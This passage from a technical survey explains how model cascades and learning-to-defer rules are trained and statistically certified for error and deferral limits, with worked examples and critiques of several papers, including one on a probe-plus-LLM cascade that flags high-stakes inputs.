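where s is the rule's score for the query and the cascade defers if s is positive. If only the small model is wrong, training raises s. If only the large one is wrong, training lowers it. With unlimited data, s settles at the logarithm of the small model's expected cost divided by the large model's.

For query A in the earlier table, the small model errs 45% of the time. The large model errs 5% of the time, and deferring to it adds a fee of 0.05, for a total of 0.10. The score is log(0.45 / 0.10) = 1.50, so the cascade defers A. The scores for B and C are log(0.70 / 0.73) = −0.04 and log(0.10 / 0.08) = 0.22, so the cascade keeps B and defers C, as the best rule does.

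These decisions are right for the fee used in training, but changing the threshold later can produce poor ones. Suppose the designer trained without a fee. A query on which the small model errs 4% of the time and the large one 1% gets a score of log 4 = 1.39, while a query with error rates of 60% and 30% gets log 2 = 0.69. If the operator later raises the threshold from 0 to 1 to save money, the cascade still defers the first query, where the large model lowers the error rate by 3 percentage points, but stops deferring the second, where it would lower the rate by 30. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) notes that consistency results typically hold for only one fee at a time.

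They propose a different loss for rules added after training, and test how well the resulting scores work at many thresholds. Each training example gets two weights,

w_S = exp(−small model's loss / γ) and w_L = exp(−large model's loss / γ),

where γ controls how heavily a mistake counts. Weighting the data by w_S gives a collection dominated by examples that suit the small model, and w_L does the same for the large one. A scorer learns to tell the two collections apart, by minimising the average of

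w_S · λ₊(s(x)) + w_L · λ₋(s(x)),

where λ₊ and λ₋ are the two halves of an ordinary loss for yes-or-no classification. From the scorer's output one can work out the ratio of the two collections' densities at x, and the cascade defers when this ratio is low.

With γ = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. The ratios for queries A, B and C are then 0.64, 0.96 and 0.94. An operator who can defer at most two of these queries would set the cutoff at 0.95, which defers A and C. The operator can change the deferral rate by moving the cutoff, without retraining.

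Soen and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. It did about as well as competing methods on clean data, and came first or second with noisy labels, rare classes or specialised experts. The strongest competing method, which predicts the difference in correctness between the two models, beat it in two of these settings but failed badly in another. Their theorems cover a fixed deferral penalty and threshold, so only the experiments support the good results at other thresholds.

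### Experts who charge for training data or change over time

Training a rule for several experts normally requires every expert's answer to every training example, which means 100,000 calls for ten experts and 10,000 examples. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to at most one call per example. The method keeps a set of candidate rules that fit the data so far about as well as the best one. For each new example, it picks an expert at random, then queries that expert with a probability that depends on how much the candidates' losses for choosing that expert differ. An answer that had a 20% chance of being collected counts five times, so the estimated losses remain correct on average.

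On ten datasets, the method matched the accuracy of training on every expert's answers, with less than 40% of the queries on tasks with two classes and less than 30% on tasks with more. Much of this saving comes from the limit of one call per example. Each class had its own simulated expert, so the limit alone capped queries at 50% of the full number for two classes and 4% for 26 classes. This limit on training queries is separate from any limit on how often the finished cascade defers.

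Experts can also become unavailable or lose accuracy. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, update the rule after every query, using only the result of the action taken. If the system consults one expert, it never learns what the others would have said. To keep learning about them, it sometimes acts at random, which can mean giving a random answer. Under the schedule in their main theorem, the chance of a random action is 10% at the thousandth query and 1% at the millionth.

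The rule's regret is the extra loss it accumulates over T queries compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Under strong assumptions about how well linear rules fit the task, expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on average extra loss per query falls tenfold when the number of queries rises a thousandfold. If one action is nearly always clearly best, the bound improves to √T. In a test on 100,000 news articles, three simulated experts were sometimes unavailable, and the topics they knew changed. The system kept consulting experts who were highly accurate on the articles it sent them. However, low regret doesn't imply a low error rate, since the best fixed rule may itself make many errors. And because the rule keeps changing, a certificate for one version doesn't cover the next.

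### Certifying the finished rule

To get a guarantee, the operator freezes the trained model and rule, computes the rule's score on fresh calibration queries, and sets the threshold with the tests in the previous section. The guarantee holds no matter how the designer trained the rule, even with an inconsistent loss.

The same approach can cap the deferral rate. Whether a frozen rule defers depends only on the query and the model's output, so this calibration needs no labels. An operator can therefore use thousands of logged queries. A stricter threshold defers more, so the test starts with the loosest threshold and moves to stricter ones.

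Suppose the score in the earlier example came from a trained rule, and the operator wants to defer at most 45% of queries. The table gives binomial upper bounds at 95% confidence from the same 1,000 calibration queries.

| Threshold | Deferred | Upper bound on deferral rate | Upper bound on conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 200 | 22.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 32.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 42.6% | 4.4% |
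| 0.85 | 550 | 57.6% | 4.3% |

The test for the deferral rate passes thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, then stops. The test for a 5% conditional error passed every threshold from 0.95 down to 0.80. The operator can therefore choose 0.80 and have at least 90% confidence that both guarantees hold. The operator can also guarantee an average cost of at most 1 + 10 × 0.426 = 5.3 units per query. With a cap of 40%, no threshold would pass both tests, and the operator would need a better score, more calibration data or a weaker guarantee.

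A certified deferral rate does not cap the number of deferrals on a given day. If the true rate is 30%, a day with 1,000 queries will have more than 300 deferrals almost half the time. A system that defers a fixed number of queries from each batch can guarantee the count, but it has to wait for a full batch before deciding.

### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2026) combines a trained rule with this kind of certificate. Its cascade monitors a language model for high-stakes inputs, which could lead to unsafe interactions. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations and adds almost no computation. The second is a large language model that reads the input itself. If the cascade calls the second stage, its score replaces the probe's.

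An obvious rule is to call the large model when the probe is unsure. Pona and colleagues instead train on the delegation value of a call,

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the probe gives to it. In one test case, a routine report on a wrist scan, the probe gave a 5% probability of high stakes and the expert nearly 100%. The right label was low stakes, so v was about −0.95 and calling the expert would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. In another case, someone asked how to damage a car. The probe confidently called this low stakes and the expert corrected it, for a value of nearly +1. A rule based on the probe's uncertainty got both cases wrong. It called the expert about the scan and not about the car.

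Computing v requires the correct label and the expert's answer, which the system doesn't have when it decides whether to defer. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe on the same activations to predict v, and call the expert if the prediction d(x) exceeds a threshold λ. With the stronger of the two experts they tried, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

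The operator can then choose between two forms of the problem:

- **Certified budget:** minimise the estimated error, subject to P(share of inputs sent to the expert ≤ α_B) ≥ 1 − δ_B.
- **Certified error:** minimise the estimated share of inputs sent to the expert, subject to P(final error ≤ α_P) ≥ 1 − δ_P.

Both are high-probability guarantees. The method certifies one quantity and only estimates the other.

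Calibration uses two separate groups of labelled inputs. On the smaller group, the method estimates the error and expert use at each threshold, and drops any threshold that another matches or beats on both. It then tests the remaining thresholds on the larger group with binomial tests in a fixed sequence. For a budget on expert calls, the sequence runs from the fewest calls to the most. For an error limit, it runs from the lowest estimated error to the highest, because calling the expert more often can make accuracy worse. This order may be imperfect, but the guarantee still holds because the estimates come from separate data. Among the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one with the lowest estimated error under a budget, or the lowest estimated expert use under an error limit. An operator can always meet a budget by never calling the expert, but an error limit may be impossible to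 certify, in which case the method returns no rule.

Pona and colleagues used four datasets covering online harm, clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to use software tools. The probes read activations from Llama 3.2 1B, and the stronger expert was Gemma 3 27B. With a budget of 35%, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that sends the expert a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs on which the probe is least certain. Choosing the same fixed share by predicted delegation value instead gave the same gain, so the improvement came from using predicted delegation value rather than from the calibration.

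Calibration mattered more when the expert was less accurate overall than the probe. When allowed to defer up to 80% of inputs, the method deferred only about 35% and was more accurate than the batch method, which had to defer the full 80%.

Both guarantees were checked on 500 random splits of the data, allowing a 10% chance of failure. With a budget of 30% and the stronger expert, the share of inputs sent to the expert exceeded the budget in 8.6% of splits without the step that drops inferior thresholds, and in 3.0% with it.

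One experiment set a 20% limit on final error and compared the method with an alternative that skipped the statistical test and accepted any threshold whose observed error was within the limit.

| | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Splits in which the error exceeded 20% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits in which the method returned a rule | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |
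| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The last two rows cover only the splits with a rule. The certificate more than doubled the use of the expert, and a third of the splits had no certified rule. Counting splits without a rule as successes also lowers the failure rate. Among splits with a rule, the error exceeded the limit in 5.6 / 66.0 = 8.5%, still below 10%.

The small calibration set causes part of the expense. The tests used about 555 inputs, so a threshold could pass only if its observed error was at most about 17.7%. With 5,000 inputs, the limit would have been about 19.3%.

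A certified budget also depends on the mix of inputs. With an overall budget of 20%, the cascade sent about 32% of the online-harm inputs to the expert, but 7.5% of the tool requests. A service that calibrated on this mixture and later received only inputs like the online-harm ones would exceed its budget by more than half. The datasets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, so an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless would have to recalibrate on that traffic before relying on either guarantee.

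## Certifying a cascade stage by stage

The guarantees so far have covered a single hand-off, but a cascade with three or more answerers has more than one. Certifying each model separately does not certify the whole cascade, because every stage after the first receives only the queries that earlier stages deferred, and those tend to be harder than average.

The operator of the example cascade might add a medium-sized model between the small and large models and promise a conditional error of at most 5% on the answers that the small and medium models keep. The small model has already passed, with 18 errors in 600 accepted answers and an upper bound of 4.4%. On all 1,000 calibration queries, the medium model would accept 750 answers and get 27 of them wrong. Its upper bound is 4.9%, so it passes too.

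| Queries | Answers the medium model accepts | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 750 | 27 | 3.6% |
| The 600 that the small model keeps | 550 | 3 | 0.5% |
| The 400 that the small model defers | 200 | 24 | 12.0% |

In the cascade, however, the 600 easier queries never reach the medium model. It sees only the other 400, and 12% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Together the two models accept 800 answers, of which 18 + 24 = 42 are wrong. The cascade's error rate is therefore 5.25%, although each model passed a 5% test.

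One remedy is to test each stage on the queries that will reach it. Another is to bound each stage's errors as a share of all queries, so that the operator can add the bounds.

### Testing each stage on what it will receive

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, test each stage on the inputs that reach it. Their cascade consists of judges, which are language models that predict which of two texts people would prefer. An error is a verdict that disagrees with the human annotators. If a judge isn't confident enough, the pair of texts goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge isn't confident enough either, the cascade gives no verdict. The method guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that when the cascade does give a verdict, the probability of error is at most α.

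For K judges, the calibration works as follows.

1. Run the fixed-sequence test for the cheapest judge on the whole calibration set, at level δ/K instead of δ, and set its threshold.
2. Remove the calibration queries that this judge accepts at that threshold.
3. Test the next judge on the remaining queries, again at level δ/K, and repeat until every judge has a threshold.

Let R_k be the true error rate among the queries that judge k accepts after all earlier judges have deferred. Let w_k be the share of all accepted queries that judge k accepts. These shares add up to one, and the cascade's conditional error is

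R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K·R_K ≤ the largest R_k,

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The cascade can therefore break the limit only if at least one judge breaks it. Each judge does so with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any of the K judges does is at most δ. This argument treats the queries left for a later judge as a fresh sample, although they also helped to set the earlier thresholds. The next section takes up whether an operator may reuse calibration data in this way.

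With two tested stages and δ = 0.05, each test in the example runs at 0.025. The small model's bound rises from 4.4% to 4.7%, but it still passes. The medium model is tested on the 400 deferred queries, where it makes 24 errors in 200 accepted answers. This gives a bound of about 17%, so it fails at this threshold. The operator would have to use a stricter threshold or let the medium model defer everything, which wastes money but keeps the guarantee.

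Splitting δ among the judges requires relatively few extra calibration answers. When three judges share δ = 0.05 equally, a judge that makes no errors needs 80 accepted answers to certify a 5% limit, compared with 59 if it had all of δ to itself. A bigger problem is that each stage leaves fewer calibration queries for the next. If the small model accepts 600 of 1,000 calibration queries and the next model accepts half of the rest, a third stage has only 200 queries from which to get its 80 accepted answers. An operator planning a long cascade should therefore calculate the size of the calibration set by working backwards from the last stage.

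### What the judges achieved

A judge needs a confidence score, but the probability it assigns to its own verdict turned out to be a poor one. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with competing replies, Mistral 7B gave a random correct verdict a higher probability than a random wrong one only 46% of the time, worse than chance. Jung and colleagues instead used a method they call simulated annotators, in which they prompt the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different person, and average the probabilities. This raised Mistral's figure to 63%.

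Most of the improvement may come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real people. For GPT-4, the average gap between stated confidence and actual agreement fell from 0.217 to 0.095 when the prompts included real preferences, and to 0.113 when the preferences were randomly assigned.

The main tests used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, all long outdated. The table shows results on ChatArena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, for a target of 85% agreement with people. Each of the 1,000 runs used a random split of the data, with 500 calibration pairs and δ = 0.1.

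| Method | Pairs with a verdict | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, keeping verdicts with confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold tuned without a margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified cascade of three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The tuned threshold missed the target in nearly half of the runs, as expected of a point estimate. The cascade met the target slightly more often than the guaranteed 90%, and it gave verdicts on slightly more pairs.

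GPT-4 gave 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts but ran on about 48% of all pairs, because every pair that ended without a verdict had also reached it. The cascade gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs and none on the other 36.8%, so the share that reached GPT-4 was 17.5% × 63.2% + 36.8%.

Using more simulated annotators also raises the cost. With five per judge, the cascade's OpenAI models cost 2.85 times as much as a single ordinary GPT-4 pass over every pair. With one, they cost 0.66 times as much, and the cascade still gave verdicts on 60.9% of pairs and met the target in 90.3% of runs. Going from one annotator to five added 2.3 percentage points of coverage and more than quadrupled the cost.

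For a target of 80%, the researchers also built a cascade with Mixtral 8x7B in place of GPT-4. It met the target as often as the cascade with GPT-4, but gave verdicts on 68.3% of pairs instead of 77.6%. Because the method tests every judge against the same limit, replacing a strong judge with a weaker one reduces the number of verdicts and leaves their reliability about the same.

Some of the pairs that the cascade declined to judge probably couldn't be decided reliably by any judge. Three to five people compared each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90% of the annotators agreed with the majority on pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 82% on pairs it declined. A stronger model may not help much with such cases, since people disagree about the answer.

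### Choosing among more than two candidates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the method to judges that pick the best of 5 to 20 responses. With many candidates, a judge spreads its probability over several good ones, and its top probability becomes a worse guide to whether people would agree. The researchers compared the judge's agreement with people at 20 confidence thresholds, two at a time. For Qwen2.5 72B judging summaries from the TL;DR dataset, the stricter threshold had lower agreement in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty.

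Their method first draws up a shortlist. For each calibration query, it finds the judge's rank for the response people preferred. Split conformal prediction on these ranks sets the length so that the shortlist contains the preferred response with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks the top response if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold; otherwise, the query goes to the next judge. A fixed-sequence test sets that threshold for an error limit ε, using only the calibration queries whose shortlists contain the preferred response.

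Together, the two guarantees imply that an accepted verdict agrees with people with probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), which is 81% if both limits are 10%. But the shortlist's 90% is an average over all queries, and the rate could be lower on the accepted ones. Li and colleagues therefore assume that shortlists become no more likely to omit the preferred response as the judge's lead grows. Their data support this. With ten candidate summaries and GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, the omission rate was 7.1% over all queries and 0.3% where the lead was at least 0.8.

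Another problem is that the shortlist's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, while the combined guarantee is meant to hold with confidence 1 − δ for the set the operator has. An operator can avoid both problems by setting the shortlist's length on separate data, counting every omission as an error, and testing the lead thresholds against a single limit of 19%.

On TL;DR with ten candidates, the researchers compared five cascades with and without shortlists. With shortlists, the cascades met the 81% target in 91% to 94% of runs and gave verdicts on 74% to 81% of queries. Without shortlists, they met the target in 64% to 68% of runs.

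Li and colleagues' explanation for those failures, the weak link between confidence and agreement, is unconvincing. A fixed-sequence test stays valid whichever way the error rate moves, so a weak link should reduce the number of verdicts but leave the success rate near 90%.

The reported figures also conflict. When GPT-OSS 120B judged alone without a shortlist, its agreement averaged 85% across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, yet it reportedly fell below 81% in nearly a quarter of them. With that average and standard deviation, agreement could fall that low in at most about one run in six, whatever the shape of the distribution. The shortlist may well be useful, but these success rates are weak evidence for it.

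The labels are also weaker for queries that had too few responses, because the researchers generated more with other models and assumed that people would still prefer the original winner.

### Accepting the only answer left

Conformal Cascade, a method by Dou and colleagues, builds a prediction set at every stage and accepts an answer when it is the only one in the set. Each stage's cutoff comes from all the calibration queries, including those that earlier stages would have accepted. The guarantee still holds when later stages receive harder queries because it allows for the worst case.

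Let C_k be the prediction set at stage k. If the cascade accepts a wrong answer there, that answer is the only member of C_k, so the right answer is missing from it. Over all queries, the right answer is missing from C_k with probability at most α. Therefore

P(stage k accepts and is wrong) ≤ P(right answer not in C_k) ≤ α.

A query can stop at only one stage, so adding up the K stages gives

P(accepted and wrong) ≤ K·α.

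This guarantee bounds the accepted-error risk in expectation. To guarantee 5% with three stages, the operator can set α to 1.67% at each. The levels can differ between stages, as long as they add up to 5%.

The factor K is sometimes necessary. Suppose a cascade has two stages, each with α = 5%, and each stage's prediction sets omit the right answer on 50 of 1,000 queries. The small model accepts 600 queries, including all 50 on which its sets omit the right answer. The medium model accepts the other 400, including all 50 on which its sets omit the right answer. The cascade then accepts wrong answers on 100 of the 1,000 queries, or 10%, which is 2α.

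Dou and colleagues show that the bound tightens to α under an assumption that they call selection preservation. It requires that

P(right answer in C_k, given that the cascade stops at stage k) ≥ 1 − α

at every stage. The accepted-error risk is then at most α times the sum of the probabilities of stopping at each stage, and those probabilities add up to one. The example violates the assumption, since the small model is wrong on 50 of the 600 queries that stop with it, or 8.3%. Such violations are easy to imagine. A set with one answer leaves out all the others, so the omissions are likely to concentrate among exactly the sets that the cascade accepts.

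### A worked example with sixteen samples

The method needs no token probabilities. It samples each model 16 times and scores each answer as one minus its share of the samples. In the paper's example, the model answers a four-option question with A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each.

| Option | Samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.375 |
| B | 4 | 0.750 |
| C | 1 | 0.938 |
| D | 1 | 0.938 |

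With a cutoff of 0.50, only A remains, so the stage accepts it. With a cutoff of 0.80, A and B both remain, so the query goes to the next model. A smaller α selects a later position in the sorted calibration scores, which gives a higher cutoff and larger sets. An operator who lowers α to make the cascade safer will therefore see more deferrals. The paper gets this relationship backwards when it attributes the cutoff of 0.50 to a small α.

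An optional setting lets a stage accept sets of two or three answers and return the most frequent answer in the set. In the example, the stage would return A even with the cutoff at 0.80. But the bound then covers only whether the right answer is in the set, which does little to limit how often the cascade returns a wrong one.

A calibration question scores 1 if the model never produces the right answer in 16 tries. If more than about a fraction α of the questions score 1, the cutoff is also 1 and every option passes. The stage then defers every query, even one on which all 16 samples agree. For example, if a 5% error budget is split equally between two stages, the small model must produce the right answer at least once in 16 tries on about 97.5% of all queries, or the first stage will defer them all. The fixed-sequence test that Jung and colleagues use has no such requirement, because it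 can certify the most confident answers of a model that does badly overall.

### How the prediction sets performed

Dou and colleagues tested two-stage cascades from four model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, for 72 combinations in all. With α = 0.10, the first stage of the Llama cascade accepted anywhere from 95.6% of questions on Belebele, a reading test, to 0% on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which are much harder. It accepted 31.3% on MMLU. The large model cost 2.7 times as much as the small one, so the first stage had to accept more than about 37% of questions for the cascade to cost less than the large model alone.

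The omission rate was exactly zero in 22 of the 72 combinations. The cutoff seems to have reached 1 in these cases, since the typical set on MMLU-Pro contained all ten options. A set with every option always includes the right answer, so coverage can be high even when accuracy is low. On GPQA-Diamond, the Llama cascade's final sets never omitted the right answer, but its accuracy was at most 35.3% at any setting tested. When the final set holds several answers, the cascade returns the most frequent one, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

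Elsewhere the omission rate sometimes exceeded α = 10%. In the Llama cascade it was 13.0% on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, and 12.4% on ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The highest rate in any combination was 13.8%, below the proven limit of 2α = 20%. The researchers consider these rates consistent with the assumption that would lower the limit to 10%.

One of their own results suggests otherwise. With the Gemma models, the omission rate on MMLU was 12.8%, measured on 9,830 questions after calibration on about 4,200. Chance could explain an excess of about one point at that sample size, but not 2.8 points. The researchers suggest that operators who accept the assumption can set α equal to the target error rate, but dividing the target by the number of stages is safer.

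In the paper's main accuracy comparison, Conformal Cascade beat the best of the simpler deferral rules in 49 of the 72 combinations, tied in 6 and lost in 17. For each combination, the researchers tried 15 settings of their method and 12 of the simpler rules, then reported the setting from each group that scored highest on the test questions. An operator would have no test labels for choosing settings, so these results do not show how accurate either approach would be in use.

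The worst loss is also puzzling. On AGI-Eval, a collection of standardised exams, the Phi cascade deferred every question and scored 45.7%, while the large Phi model alone scored 51.0%. The researchers attribute this to the fallback, which picks the most frequent answer from the last prediction set rather than from all the samples. But the most frequent answer always has the lowest score, as A does in the example, so every nonempty set contains it and the two rules must give the same answer, apart from ties. The gap probably comes from another implementation difference. The same doubt applies to the gains reported over the large Llama model on the hardest MMLU-Pro questions, where the cascade also deferred everything.

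### Giving each stage a share of the error budget

A cascade's conditional error is an average of its stages' conditional errors, so each stage in *Trust or Escalate* can have the full limit α. But accepted-error risk adds up across stages, so they have to share one limit. Sun and colleagues make this sharing explicit in compositional conformal risk control (CompCRC).

A stage's contribution is the probability that a random query reaches it, it accepts its own answer, and the answer is wrong. If the medium model in the opening example accepts 200 of 1,000 queries and gets 24 wrong, its conditional error is 12% but its contribution is 2.4%. Since at most one stage accepts each query, the contributions add up to the cascade's accepted-error risk. The operator gives stage k a budget α_k, with α₁ + … + α_K = α, and proceeds as follows.

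1. Choose the budgets and thresholds on one set of labelled queries, compare the candidates on another, and freeze the best one.
2. For each stage, run the whole frozen cascade on n_k fresh labelled queries, and count the m_k queries on which that stage accepts a wrong answer.
3. Check that (m_k + 1)/(n_k + 1) ≤ α_k.
4. Launch the cascade if every stage passes. Otherwise use a fallback policy chosen in advance, such as sending everything to the strongest model.

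The check adds one imaginary error, as conformal risk control does, but it only determines whether a frozen cascade is deployed and doesn't choose the threshold.

The proof starts with one stage. We add the next live query to the stage's n certification queries, and let S be the number of these n + 1 queries on which the stage would accept a wrong answer. We then treat each of the n + 1 queries in turn as the live one and run the check on the other n. The errors among those n, plus the imaginary error, total at least S. So if the check passes for at least one choice of live query, then S/(n + 1) ≤ α_k.

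Exchangeability makes the real live query equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The probability that the check passes and the live query is also an error is therefore at most S/(n + 1), and it is zero if the check fails for every choice. Either way, it is at most α_k. The cascade goes live only if all the checks pass, which is no more likely than that any one of them passes. Adding up the stages gives

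P(the cascade goes live, and a stage accepts a wrong answer) ≤ α₁ + … + α_K = α.

If an error budget of 5% is split equally over three stages, with 400 certification queries for each, every stage must satisfy (m + 1)/401 ≤ 1.67%, where m is its number of errors. Each stage can therefore make at most 5 errors, an observed rate of 1.25%. The three stages together contribute at most 3.75%, which leaves at least 1.25 percentage points of the budget unused.

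An equal split can also reject a good cascade. The small model in the running example contributes 1.8%, or about 7 errors in 400, and would pass its check only about a quarter of the time. With budgets of 3%, 1% and 1%, it could make up to 11 errors and would pass about 94% of the time, but the other two stages could make only 3 errors each. The operator can sensibly base the split on each stage's contribution in past traffic, provided they set it before looking at the certification data.

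The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it counts a cascade that fails certification as having no accepted errors. If a stage with a 1.67% budget really contributed 3%, it would pass its check about 2% of the time, and would then still contribute 3% after launch. To be 95% confident that a cascade that passes is within budget, the operator can test each stage with the binomial bound at δ/3. Each stage could then make at most one error in 400, instead of five.

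### Certified, but worse than one model

Sun and colleagues built a cascade from Llama 3.2 3B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen3 14B, and tested it on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. They tried several ways of dividing the budget, and for the main results they chose one that gave cheaper models larger shares. The table shows results with a total limit of 45%. One call to the smallest model costs 1 unit.

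| Benchmark | Cascade accuracy | Cascade cost | GLM-4 accuracy | GLM-4 cost | Lowest limit certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.95 | 85.0% | 1.67 | 35% |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.76 | 86.7% | 1.67 | 30% |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.73 | 69.3% | 1.67 | 40% |

On all three benchmarks, the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade. Its error rates of 15.0%, 13.3% and 30.7% were also well below the lowest limits the cascade could certify. A limit of 45% barely restricts these models, since even the smallest one was wrong on only 25.3% of MMLU questions when it answered all of them.

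The method produced this result partly because it only required each candidate to be at least as accurate as a simple router and never compared candidates with a single model. With more than half of the budget, the smallest model could keep many answers that GLM-4 would have improved. An equal split raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points but also raised the cost. An operator should measure each model alone on the same queries before certifying a cascade.

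The separate checks are useful because they identify the stage that caused a failure. On GSM8K with a limit of 25%, the three statistics added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade was rejected because the last stage made 11 errors in 384 queries and its budget allowed 10. On HellaSwag with a limit of 35%, the middle stage failed, with a statistic of 11.0% against a budget of 8.8%. An operator could tighten the failing stage's threshold or give it a larger budget, but would then need fresh certification data. A single check on the cascade's total errors would not reject a cascade just because one stage exceeded its budget, but it would not show which stage to fix.

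On MMLU with the 45% limit, the three certification statistics added up to 40.6%, but accepted-error risk on the test questions was only 16.7%. With about 300 questions in each set, sampling error cannot account for a gap of 24 points. Either the certification questions were much harder than the test questions, or the two measurements differed in some other way. The guarantee assumes that the certification and test questions are exchangeable. Here the mismatch made the certificate too cautious, but a mismatch in the other direction would have made it false.

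The researchers also ran a three-stage Conformal Cascade on the same 300 MMLU questions. It reached 85.0% accuracy at a cost of 34.6 units per question, mostly because it drew 16 samples from every model it used. GLM-4 alone reached the same accuracy at a cost of 1.67 units. They set α to 45% at each stage, so the proven bound of K·α was 135% and guaranteed nothing.

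## Certifying the whole cascade at once, and reusing calibration data

Testing each stage against its own error budget allows fewer errors than testing the whole cascade at once. With 400 certification queries, a total limit of 5% and 95% confidence, three stages with equal budgets can make at most one error each, or three in all. A single test of the complete cascade on the same queries allows twelve. This test treats all the thresholds as one setting and counts every wrong answer that any stage accepts, so one stage can make more errors if another makes fewer.

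### Two thresholds as one setting

In CascadeFilter, a document-filtering system by He and colleagues, a small model first reads short extracts from a document. If its score is too low, the same model reads the full text, and if that score is also too low, GPT-5.5 answers. An error is defined as a disagreement with GPT-5.5, so documents that reach the last stage add no errors.

In the paper's cost example, a document scores 0.85 on the extracts and 0.90 on the full text, and the three stages cost 1, 3 and 20 units.

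| First threshold | Second threshold | Where the document stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | Small model, extracts | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | Small model, full text | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | GPT-5.5 | 1 + 3 + 20 = 24 |

Raising the second threshold can only remove errors, because it moves documents from the small model to GPT-5.5. Raising the first can add errors, because the small model sometimes does worse with the full text than with the extracts. Suppose it gets document A right from the extracts and wrong from the full text, and does the reverse on document B. Their first-stage scores are 0.3 and 0.7, and the second stage would accept the small model's answer on either document. A first threshold of 0.2 accepts both answers from the extracts, with one error. A threshold of 0.5 sends only A to the second stage, and both answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.8 sends both documents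 to the second stage, leaving one error.

### Searching for the cheapest certified pair

He and colleagues use the orderly behaviour of the second threshold to organise the search.

1. Fix a list of first thresholds and a list of second thresholds from the distribution of scores, and calculate what each pair would cost. This needs no labels from GPT-5.5.
2. Draw a random sample of documents without replacement, and have GPT-5.5 label it.
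3. For each first threshold, test the second thresholds from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. With L first thresholds, run every test at level δ/L.
4. Use the cheapest pair that passed. If none passed, send everything to GPT-5.5.

Each first threshold and its sequence of second thresholds form a track. The usual argument for fixed-sequence testing shows that the probability of certifying a bad pair in a given track is at most δ/L. These probabilities add up to at most δ over the L tracks, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair that passed is within the limit and the operator can choose among them by cost. The tracks can share one sample because adding up probabilities doesn't require independent tests.

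Suppose there are two candidates for the first threshold, 0.90 and 0.80, the limit on the disagreement rate is 5%, and δ = 0.05. Each candidate is tested at the 0.025 level, and a binomial test on 1,000 documents allows up to 36 disagreements. The small model reads 700 full texts if the first threshold is 0.90, and 400 if it is 0.80. The costs per 1,000 documents use the prices above.

| First threshold | Second threshold | Disagreements (first + second stage) | Sent to GPT-5.5 | Result | Cost |
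|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 450 | Pass | 12,100 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 250 | Pass | 8,100 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 6 + 26 = 32 | 150 | Pass | 6,100 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 22 + 2 = 24 | 300 | Pass | 8,200 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 22 + 9 = 31 | 180 | Pass | 5,800 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 22 + 19 = 41 | 110 | Fail | 4,400 |

The search picks thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, at a cost of 5,800 units. If each of the two stages instead got half the limit and half of δ, the first could not use 0.80, because 22 disagreements in 1,000 are too many to certify a 2.5% limit. The operator would have to use 0.90 and 0.85, which costs 40% more.

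These figures leave out the computation used by the search. To compare the pairs, CascadeFilter first runs the small model on the full text of every document that any first threshold could defer, which in the example is 700 documents whichever pair it chooses. With this included, the pair 0.80 and 0.85 needs 6,700 units for this collection, and 0.90 and 0.75 becomes the most efficient at 6,100. He and colleagues give a formula for this total and note that it can favour a different pair, but their definition of the most efficient pair doesn't use it.

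### How many labels the search needs

CascadeFilter uses a betting test adjusted for sampling without replacement, instead of a binomial test. Suppose exactly 10% of a collection of 9,378 documents are disagreements, and the first 100 labels show none. The disagreement rate among the remaining documents must be 10.1%, so the test can update the odds after each label. The adjustment is small here but grows as the sample covers more of the collection. The guarantee covers only that collection, so a new collection needs a new sample.

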